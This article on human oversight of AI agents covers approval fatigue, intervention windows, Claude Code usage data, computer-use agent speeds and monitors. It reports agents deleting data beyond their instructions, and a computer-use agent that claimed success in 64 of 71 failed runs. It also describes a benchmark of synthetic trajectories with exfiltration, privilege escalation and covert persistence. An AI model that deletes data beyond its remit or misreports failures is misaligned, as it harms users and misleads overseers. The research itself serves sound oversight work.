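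Copies that update automatically may not protect data, because they can repeat the deletion. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund that had $124 billion in assets. No AI agent was involved. The fund had copies in other regions, but only a backup with another company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

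### Pausing before destructive commands

Another option is to make the agent wait before it deletes anything. When Prisma, a tool for managing databases, detects that an agent is sending one of the most destructive commands, it refuses to run the command until a person explicitly consents. Railway's own assistant collects its destructive changes and applies them only after the user has reviewed and approved them.

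Yue had also asked for approval before the agent acted, and PocketOS's agent had been given written rules against running destructive commands unless someone requested them. Both safeguards relied on the model following instructions, which is much weaker protection than software that holds a command until someone answers. Crane agrees and argues that the services an agent uses should enforce the pause.

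Even if an agent pauses for approval, the person can still make the wrong decision. Claude Code's user had asked for a rebuilt copy and would probably have approved a request to delete the old one. A request that gave the number of files, 55,550 when the copy held 7,332, would have been much more informative. People may also approve requests out of habit, which was a risk with Citigroup's warning boxes too. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues on Prisma's behalf that tools should make it impossible to start a catastrophic action, and that better warnings are not the answer. Prisma sells such a tool, but the argument is sound for actions that an agent never needs to take. It doesn't help with deletions that are sometimes part of the agent's job.

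### Deliberate pacing

Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) make a more general proposal in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*. They distinguish speed, the amount of software produced per unit of time, from pace, how that speed is distributed over time. Under deliberate pacing, a team chooses when an agent works on its own and when it waits. The team might pause the agent before an important decision takes effect, hold back later work until a review is complete, or change when the agent presents its results.

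In the main example, which involves no deletion, an agent chooses an outside software component, builds several parts of a program around it and writes the tests, all without asking. There is no single point at which the choice becomes irreversible, but the longer the agent continues, the more work a developer who disagrees has to redo to reverse it. If the agent asks too early, though, the developer may not yet know enough to decide.

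Human oversight takes attention and development time. Reichel and colleagues point out that as agents get faster, human involvement adds proportionally more time to a task, even if it takes no longer than before. A 10-minute review adds 2% to a task that takes a programmer eight hours, but 50% to one that an agent finishes in 20 minutes. Frequent interruptions may also slow a team down without improving its work, so they recommend neither constant checking nor uninterrupted autonomy.

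The proposal has little evidence behind it so far. It rests on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature, and nearly all assume that people write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues present the proposal as a vision and plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review afterwards. They will measure how well developers spot and influence what the agent does, and how much effort, time and rework each approach requires.

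Until such results exist, a team can make a rough calculation of its own. A pause is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the time lost if one goes ahead, and *c* the time the pause costs. Suppose that a pause takes one minute and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions. If a bad deletion would cost 200 hours of rebuilding, the pause pays for itself when more than one such action in 6,000 is harmful. If the team could undo the mistake in ten minutes, at least one in five would have to be harmful. Pausing before every action would therefore waste a great deal of time, and the cost of pausing only before irreversible ones depends on how common they are.

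## Usage records from Claude Code

Records of ordinary use include sessions in which nothing went wrong, unlike incident reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and agents that run on the company's models.

The study uses two sources, Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when the agent started, when it stopped and whether the user interrupted it. Nearly all of that work is programming. Thousands of customers run their own agents through the API, and those agents do more varied work. But Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it examined tool calls individually and couldn't time a whole task.

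### How long a turn lasts

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it stopped for any reason. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

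The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain part of the fall. Anthropic also suggests that people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of the freedom users give an agent, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

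Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 sessions but counts actions instead of minutes. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100.

Two other groups have published times. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software to track their programmers' work. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

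| Source | Median turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 45 s | 99.9th percentile: over 45 min at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 min | 99th percentile: 27 min; 99.9th: 94 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 s | 99th percentile: 44 min |

The medians agree well, given that Jellyfish counts in whole minutes. The long turns are harder to compare, since Jellyfish includes idle time. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

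None of these figures measures an intervention window. A turn usually contains several tool calls, each with its own irreversible point. In a 45-minute turn, an agent might delete a database in the last second, or it might only edit files that the user can restore a month later.

The logs from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long a person has to stop a single step. The model typically took 5.7 seconds to write its output, and the tool call then ran for 0.3 seconds. If the agent decides on a command at the start of the step and the effect is permanent once the command has run, a person has about 6 seconds to stop it. Given the response times from the email example, they would be in time about 6% of the time. Someone who saw the command only when the model had finished writing it would have 0.3 seconds, barely longer than a simple reaction time.

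Understanding what an agent has done takes far longer than that. In an experiment in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about recordings of coding agents. They averaged 99.7 seconds per question with the agent's ordinary logs and 44.0 seconds with a visual display of the steps. Even with the display, answering one question took about as long as the median turn. Some questions were about the location or cause of an error, though, and a person can often decide to stop an agent without knowing either.

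### What rising interruptions mean

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

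Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

No category is specifically about preventing damage, although some of the corrections probably did.

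Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the extra interruptions are a sign of active supervision. But the interruption rate would also rise if experienced users turned to other work, came back later and corrected what the agent had done. Anthropic counts an interruption the same whether it comes ten seconds or ten minutes after a mistake, and does not publish the delay between a bad decision and the interruption.

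Longer turns could also raise the rate without any change in attention. In Anthropic's June data, each prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where Claude rated the user an expert at the task, compared with about five for novices. Suppose that every action is equally likely to provoke an interruption. If users interrupt 5% of turns with five actions, the rate for turns with 12 actions would be

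1 − 0.95^(12/5) ≈ 11.6%

which is a larger rise than the one Anthropic observed. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, so this doesn't prove that longer turns caused the increase. It does mean that interruptions per action or per minute would be a better test of how closely people watch than interruptions per turn.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have watched less or had less to correct. Jellyfish Research found that in 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for at most 30% of the time. However, its records don't show whether a message interrupted the agent or added information, and a user who watches without typing appears inactive.

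Both kinds of interruption probably occur, but nothing published shows which is more common. The case for active supervision is weaker than it looks because it relies on a rate that longer turns would raise anyway.

### How many actions can't be undone

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

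Claude made these classifications from each call and its surrounding instructions and conversation. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting customers' data, so they checked the method on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

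The 0.8% figure is especially sensitive to labelling mistakes because irreversible calls are rare. If Claude mislabelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 60% of its "irreversible" labels would be wrong. Claude could also miss irreversible calls, since the text around a deletion may not show whether a backup exists. Some of the actions were probably simulated, and Anthropic often couldn't distinguish these from real ones.

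Even a small share adds up over a long run. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and each call is independent of the others, the chance that a run of *n* calls contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^*n*

For 100 calls, this gives a chance of about 55%, but runs that long are uncommon. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the median request led to two tool calls, which gives a chance of 1.6%. One request in ten led to 30 or more calls, which gives at least 21%, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more, which gives at least 60%.

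Irreversible calls in a run are probably not independent, because they depend on the task. An agent that sends one email to a customer may send eight, while another may edit files all day and send none. A 100-call run contains 0.8 irreversible calls on average. If they always came in batches of eight, only 10% of runs would contain any. If no run had more than one, such as sending a finished report, 80% of runs would contain one. The chance also depends on how irreversible calls are spread across kinds of work. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. If 0.2% of those calls and 1.4% of the rest were irreversible, a 100-call run would have a 47% chance, on average, of containing at least one.

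Mistakes also tend to depend on earlier mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) labels errors in 163 sessions from AgentLogs, a public collection of coding-agent logs. In one session, the agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later made a false claim about how the project was set up. In sessions held back for testing, a statistical model that used the times of earlier errors predicted later errors better than one that did not. The test sessions contained only 52 errors, the labels are provisional, and few of the errors may have been irreversible. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who finds one mistake should look for others.

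### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main difficulty with requiring approval before an agent acts, "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to that post, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But users can reject a plan because they disagree about how to do the work, while most permission prompts concern routine commands.

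Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That puts *P*c in the nuclear formula, the chance of a wrong answer, at about 86%.

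The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are with real projects. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that could also explain part of the decline within sessions. But even the early rate is very low for a command meant to look dangerous.

Auto mode, in which a program checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers rejected six, so adding a person at the prompt would have stopped few more commands in this test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers use its agents for longer without interruption. In its own earlier test, on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the program missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes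 to live systems themselves.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The February figures predate this change. Users see far fewer prompts under the new default, so interruptions provide more of the evidence about whether anyone is supervising.

Published approval times are scarce, but Codex records both the total time from a tool call to its result and the time spent running the call. The difference includes any wait for approval. Zhu and colleagues found a median difference of 0.13 seconds across 253,391 calls, with 90% at or below 0.24 seconds. The mean simple reaction time is 0.23 seconds, so nobody can have read and approved the great majority of these calls individually. Most of the remaining waits lasted less than ten seconds. These figures show that people seldom decided on individual calls. They aren't evidence of careless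 decisions, because the developers may have allowed many commands in advance.

Surveys and problem reports suggest why people stop reading prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

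Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its other actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review wouldn't reveal a command that deletes data outside the project, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so knowing about the risk isn't enough to make developers review actions closely.

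The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues more broadly that oversight "degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while judging actions that arrive faster than they can read them. When decisions become routine, people fall back on quick judgements and lose track of what the agent is doing. Over time, they lose the skills they would need to step in. The paper builds on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. It recommends deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help people catch up, and rotating the people who supervise.

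The paper contains no new measurements. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about routine decisions, since the testers missed more as the number of prompts grew. Testing the claim about skills requires studies that follow the same people for months. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users seems to be evidence against the idea that users become passive, unless longer turns explain it.

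### AgentLogs and other public records

Outside researchers can't examine Anthropic's records, but many coding sessions are public. For *AgentLogs* (2026), Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from the code-sharing website GitHub. The sessions ran from May 2025 to September 2026 and contain about 28.5 million tool calls, along with the prompts, the agents' written reasoning and the results. The sessions include failures as well as successes, and developers didn't have to opt in, so the sample is less biased towards work they were pleased with.

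A session in AgentLogs is one run of the agent, equivalent to a turn. Sessions average 45.6 tool calls, about four times the average for a request in TraceLab. These agents work in a temporary environment on GitHub's computers and then usually submit a proposed change, which a developer can refuse. People can therefore normally stop a coding mistake at least until somebody accepts the change.

That makes AgentLogs useful for studying asynchronous monitoring, but much less useful for studying people who watch an agent live. Nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. The dataset also includes developers' comments and decisions on proposed changes, but does not connect them to particular steps in the agent's log. To measure how long a mistake went unnoticed, a researcher would have to match a complaint to the step that caused it.

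Records of interactive work are smaller. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined some of these with time-stamped chat histories and analysed 20,574 sessions for cases where the agent's behaviour differed from what the developer wanted. Microsoft has far more data. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 million Copilot sessions, but according to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft published only totals and averages.

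### Timestamps for a direct measurement

Anthropic recommends that regulators ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, and advises against requiring approval of every action. To answer that question, an investigator would need to know when the following events occurred.

| Event | Where the time could come from |
|---|---|
| The divergence step | The agent's log, after reviewers identify the step |
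| The approval request and the answer | The agent's log |
| The start and end of each tool call | The agent's log |
| The irreversible point | The system acted on, such as a mail server or backup service |
| The person opening the alert or log | The user interface |
| The stop command | The user interface |
| The end of the last tool call after the stop command | The agent's log |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can already record each turn, each wait for the user's permission and each tool execution as separate timed events. It is harder to tell when an action becomes irreversible, because the agent's log may show that a deletion command finished but not that the host will keep the data for another 48 hours.

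With all the times in one record, an investigator can calculate the intervention window and the stop latency by subtraction, using the start of the model's output for a step as the time of the decision. The record also gives the correction delay, the time from the divergence step to the stop command, which is missing from Anthropic's study. If this delay were usually a few seconds, the rise in interruptions would be good evidence of active supervision, but if it were usually many minutes, later correction would be the better explanation. The number of tool calls during the delay would show how much work the agent did on a mistaken basis.

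The analysis must include mistakes that nobody interrupted. Suppose agents make 100 wrong decisions and users interrupt 30 of them, with a median delay of 20 seconds. Looking only at the interruptions would suggest that people usually react within 20 seconds, but they did so for just 15 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewers therefore have to search a random sample of sessions for divergence steps, including sessions in which the user never complained. They should also record separately when each mistake happened and when someone could first have detected it, because an agent may act on a false belief for several steps before the error becomes visible.

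Approval times also need careful interpretation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code approved 27.9% of proposed changes early on and 42.4% later, yet took longer to respond. Responses may have slowed because requests waited in a growing queue rather than because reviewers read more closely. Recording when the reviewer opened each request would separate waiting time from reading time. Recording whether each decision was right also helps, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did for 80 volunteers who approved or denied 960 proposed actions, some unsafe and some legitimate.

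Harmful irreversible calls may be too rare in ordinary logs to give reliable figures. If so, investigators can plant harmless imitations, as Anthropic did with its testers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes tests of this kind, with software that blocks the planted action before it takes effect. For agents that act without waiting, it proposes measuring the time until a person acknowledges an alert, the time until that person has competent control, and what the agent does in between. Measuring these two times separately avoids the mistake made in driving studies that stopped timing when a hand touched the wheel.

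## People supervising web and computer-use agents

A coding agent mostly runs commands, which typically finish in a fraction of a second. A computer-use agent instead works with the windows, buttons and forms that people use, either on a whole desktop or only in a web browser. It is slower, and its supervisor sees ordinary pages instead of lines of code. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, describe the usual cycle:

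1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. The model reasons about the screenshot and the task, and chooses an action.
3. The software carries out the action, such as a click or some typing.
4. The agent waits a fixed time for the page to respond, then starts again.

A person watching the agent gets two pauses in each cycle. In step 4 they can see what the last action did, and in step 2 the page usually stays still while the model works. The pause in step 2 is less useful than its length suggests because, unless the agent displays its plan, the person can't see what the model has chosen until the click.

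Many wrong clicks do no lasting harm by themselves. If an agent picks the wrong date for a ticket, the mistake becomes irreversible only when it places the order. The window is then roughly

*W* ≈ *n* × *s*

where *n* is the number of cycles from the mistake to the irreversible click and *s* is the number of seconds per cycle.

### Seconds per step

In 2025 these agents were very slow. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on an agent for Windows desktops, reports about 10 seconds of model time per step. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which studied agents on a widely used set of desktop tasks called OSWorld, found that they could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, which would have given a supervisor the most time near the end of a task, when agents usually place orders and send messages.

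By September 2026 the fastest high-scoring agents needed about a minute and a half per OSWorld task. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 set-ups on 50 of the tasks. Dividing the average task time by the average number of steps gives the time per step.

| Model and reasoning setting | Seconds per step | Actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 7.3 | 3.7 |
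| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 37.9 | 4.6 |

The last column matters as much as the first. GPT-6 Astra pauses for longer than Claude Opus 5, but then carries out about three actions in a row without taking a new screenshot. One such batch might click on a field, type into it and press Enter, so someone who spots a typing mistake has almost no time to intervene before the form is sent. Developers have a good reason to group actions, since it makes tasks faster. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra, on its highest reasoning setting, to one action at a time, the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127, with the same score.

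Developers are also trying to remove the waits. A typical set-up takes two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second wait. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that takes less than 30 milliseconds. With it, Astra's average step fell to about 12 seconds, but Astra often took its screenshot before the page had changed and needed more steps, so the whole task took slightly longer. Su and colleagues use a small second model to watch the screen and end the wait once the page has settled. This cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third, with about the same success rate. The waits mostly don't help the task, but they give a supervisor time to see the effect of one action before the agent starts the next.

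### Four ways of supervising a web agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded people and an agent working together on 400 web tasks. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did ten set tasks, such as finding a round-trip flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. They used CowPilot, a browser extension running OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. CowPilot highlights each action before carrying it out, and the user can let the agent proceed, pause it or take over.

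The recordings contain 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human ones, but the paper's averages per task work out to only about 500 human actions. The 1,476 may include pauses and resumptions, so it is a poor measure of how often people did part of the task themselves.

The researchers grouped participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it, and whether they gave control back:

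- **Takeover:** people stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.
- **Hands-on:** they stepped in often and regularly swapped control with the agent.
- **Hands-off:** they almost never stepped in.
- **Collaborative:** they made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and gave control back.

The researchers choose how many groups the method produces, and with 20 people in four groups, some groups must be small. The groups are useful descriptions, but they don't show how common each style is among users in general.

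| | Agent's working time | Person's working time |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | 93.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Tasks of the person's choice | 71.7 s | 13.8 s |

These are average durations per task. The 23.9 seconds cover only the time people spent acting, not the time they took to notice a problem or decide to step in. Someone who watched an agent go wrong for a minute and then fixed the problem in five seconds would count for only five seconds in the right-hand column. The recordings include a time for every action, so researchers could calculate the delay before someone stepped in by marking the divergence steps, although reviewers may disagree about them.

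The agent's time helps estimate the window. Dividing it by the average number of steps gives 12 to 13 seconds per step, about twice as long as Claude Opus 5 takes. This comparison is rough because the tasks and software were different.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would step in. Their test had 251 steps, and people stepped in at 37 of them. The best trained model gave 16 warnings and correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions. It was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that always predicts that nobody will step in. The reported improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points is over untrained versions of the same models, which were right less than a quarter of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, predicted 21 of the 37 interventions but also gave 74 warnings at steps where nobody stepped in.

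Even a model that perfectly predicted when users intervene would be seriously limited as a safeguard, because it would reproduce their oversights. If users rarely notice that an agent has ticked a box sharing their data, an agent relying on a model trained on their behaviour will not ask about it. In a follow-up, users rated an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention 36.8% higher than the original agent. They rated how useful and well behaved the agent seemed, so the ratings don't measure how many mistakes people caught.

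### Whether people notice mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people supervise Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six people, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

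People supervising an agent can also avoid manipulative web designs more often than people working alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 people on web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance and hidden fees. Some did the tasks themselves, and others watched an agent do them and could intervene. The supervisors avoided ten of the designs more often than the people working alone, four equally often and two less often.

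| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

The improvement came largely from caution. People often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even though they hadn't identified the manipulation. They reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than people working alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. Eight people said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. The percentages suggest that at most about a dozen people saw each design in each condition, so small differences may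 be due to chance.

Neither experiment reports the delay between a mistake and a person's objection. The closest timings come from a later test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which another 12 people reviewed finished tasks. The test compared the usual record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Usual record | New display |
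|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report the second row directly, but its averages fit only these numbers. With the new display, people worked faster and rejected fewer correct answers, but they caught no more of the wrong ones and were more confident when they missed one. Catching a mistake took about four minutes, which is longer than today's faster agents need for a whole OSWorld task. A live supervisor may need less time if they have followed the work from the start, or more if they have been doing something else.

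Supervisors are often doing something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people waiting for an agent described monitoring two things at once, because the agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Four said they sometimes ran several agents at the same time. Waiting for the agent to report a problem is also risky. In *CURA* (2026), a computer-use agent claimed to have completed the task in 64 of 71 failed runs and never declared that it had failed.

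Studies of coding agents suggest that people need a visible sign of failure to notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily found the defects that caused a visible failure but often missed the others, while remaining confident. Web agents can also make mistakes that cause no visible failure, such as placing an order for the wrong day.

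Watching agents live is only part of how people supervise them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Besides monitoring agents in real time, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results. They aimed to oversee agents efficiently rather than perfectly. The interviews can't show how many mistakes each method catches, but they suggest that testing only live monitoring will miss some of the protection people have in practice.

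### Stopping for confirmation

Some web agents stop before an important action and wait for the user. According to Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator asks before it places an order or sends an email. Magentic-UI requires approval before an action that can't be undone and lets users edit its plan before it starts. Both let the user take over the browser, for example to enter a password, and then hand control back. However, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran from start to finish and that users inspected only the final result.

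A confirmation step, like any approval before action, removes the time limit, but the user may still give the wrong answer. On the web, a time limit can return if the site releases reserved tickets or changes the price before the user answers. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined the action when the agent asked them to confirm it. However, they saw few such requests, and people who see many tend to approve them by habit.

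Confirmation also covers only the actions that trigger it. An agent that asks before paying may already have accepted the website's terms, shared a phone number or left a box ticked. Participants were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable products without asking. When it requests confirmation, the user sees one product and a price, and may never learn what the alternatives were. Asking earlier would help but would interrupt users more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error can force a restart.

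The final page may also omit evidence that the action would cause harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where this evidence could appear on an earlier screen than the one where the agent committed the action. The researchers restored each agent to the moment before it confirmed and asked whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the evidence was on the final page, but by only 5 to 12 points when it was on an earlier screen. The test involved no human reviewers, but a person who sees only the final page is even less likely to know what an earlier screen showed. A good confirmation request would therefore repeat the important details, such as the date, the seller and the refund terms.

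A page can also change after the user has approved it, for example if a pop-up covers the button or the price updates. Su and colleagues' system checks the screen just before each action and discards the action if its target is gone. A confirmation step would benefit from the same check, so that the user's approval applies only to the page they saw.

### One purchase, from the first click to the last chance to cancel

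Suppose someone asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday, and the agent, which takes one action every six seconds, chooses Sunday by mistake.

| Seconds after the first click | Agent's action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the ticket page |
| 6 | Opens the calendar |
| 12 | Chooses Sunday |
| 18 | Selects two adult tickets |
| 24 | Adds them to the basket |
| 30 | Goes to the checkout |
| 36 | Enters the buyer's name and email address |
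| 42 | Selects a saved card |
| 48 | Opens the review page |
| 54 | Clicks "Place order" |

If the museum gives no refunds and the agent doesn't ask for confirmation, the irreversible point is at 54 seconds. That is seven cycles after the wrong click, so the buyer has 42 seconds to stop the agent. We count from the click because the buyer couldn't have seen the agent's decision, which came slightly earlier. The next table shows how the agent's speed changes the buyer's chances, using the response times from the email example (a median of 15 seconds and a sigma of 0.6). The last column assumes that buyers notice half of such mistakes, about the same share as in the Magentic-UI studies.

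| Seconds per action | Window | Chance of stopping in time if the buyer notices | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 s | over 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 42 s | 96% | 48% |
| 3 | 21 s | 71% | 36% |
| 1 | 7 s | 10% | 5% |

At the speeds measured in 2026, failing to notice is a much bigger problem than running out of time. Slowing the agent from six seconds per action to 13 would barely help, unless the extra time also helped people notice. At one second per action, even an attentive buyer would usually be too late to stop it.

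An agent that carries out three actions every 15 seconds would place the order at 45 seconds, so the purchase would take about as long as it does without grouping. But if the last group contained selecting the card, opening the review page and placing the order, the buyer would see the review page only briefly. A buyer who looks at the screen only once every five minutes and needs 15 seconds to react has just a 9% chance of looking in time, even if the agent takes one action every six seconds.

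With a confirmation step, the agent pauses at 48 seconds and leaves the review page open. The buyer can return ten minutes later and still refuse. If they overlook the word "Sunday" and approve, the agent places the order, and what happens next depends on the museum.

Suppose the museum allows free cancellation for 30 minutes and sends a receipt immediately. If cancelling takes three minutes, the buyer has to open the receipt within 27 minutes. Someone who checks their email once an hour has a 45% chance of doing so, and must then notice the wrong date, which they missed on the review page. Without free cancellation, the buyer's last chance to stop the order is before they approve it, and they can't see that the date is wrong if the review page lists only "two adult tickets" and a price.

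## Testing how soon a monitor notices

In the Magentic-UI studies, people supervising a web agent missed about half of its mistakes. One remedy is a monitor, a program that reads each step an agent takes and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A person who relies on a monitor usually starts to respond only when the alarm sounds, so the monitor's delay comes out of the intervention window:

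time left for the person = intervention window − alarm delay

The alarm delay is the time from the agent's decision to the alarm. If the window is 30 seconds and the alarm takes 20, the person has 10 seconds to stop the action. In the Tempe crash, the alarm delay was longer than the window.

Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor raises an alarm anywhere in a trajectory. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of trajectories for also measuring how many steps late the alarm is.

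### Trajectories with a known divergence step

The set contains 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, all written by language models. The researchers first collected 127 incident patterns, some from agents they had monitored at work and others from public databases of security flaws and AI failures. The patterns fall into six categories: data exfiltration, privilege escalation, resource hijacking, supply chain attack, destructive action and covert persistence. For each trajectory, the researchers gave a model a task and told it either to complete the task faithfully or to depart from it at a particular step, called the divergence step. The set has 1,386 trajectories with a divergence step.

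A second model then tried to find the divergence step independently. Four of the researchers reviewed the trajectories where it disagreed with the label, along with 20% of the rest. Because the generator was told where to diverge, the benchmark has a known starting point for the clock, which would have to be inferred in real logs. However, the trajectories are less realistic. They run from 3 to 20 steps, with an average of 12.7, and the researchers acknowledge that they are cleaner than logs from real work.

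### Two measures of delay

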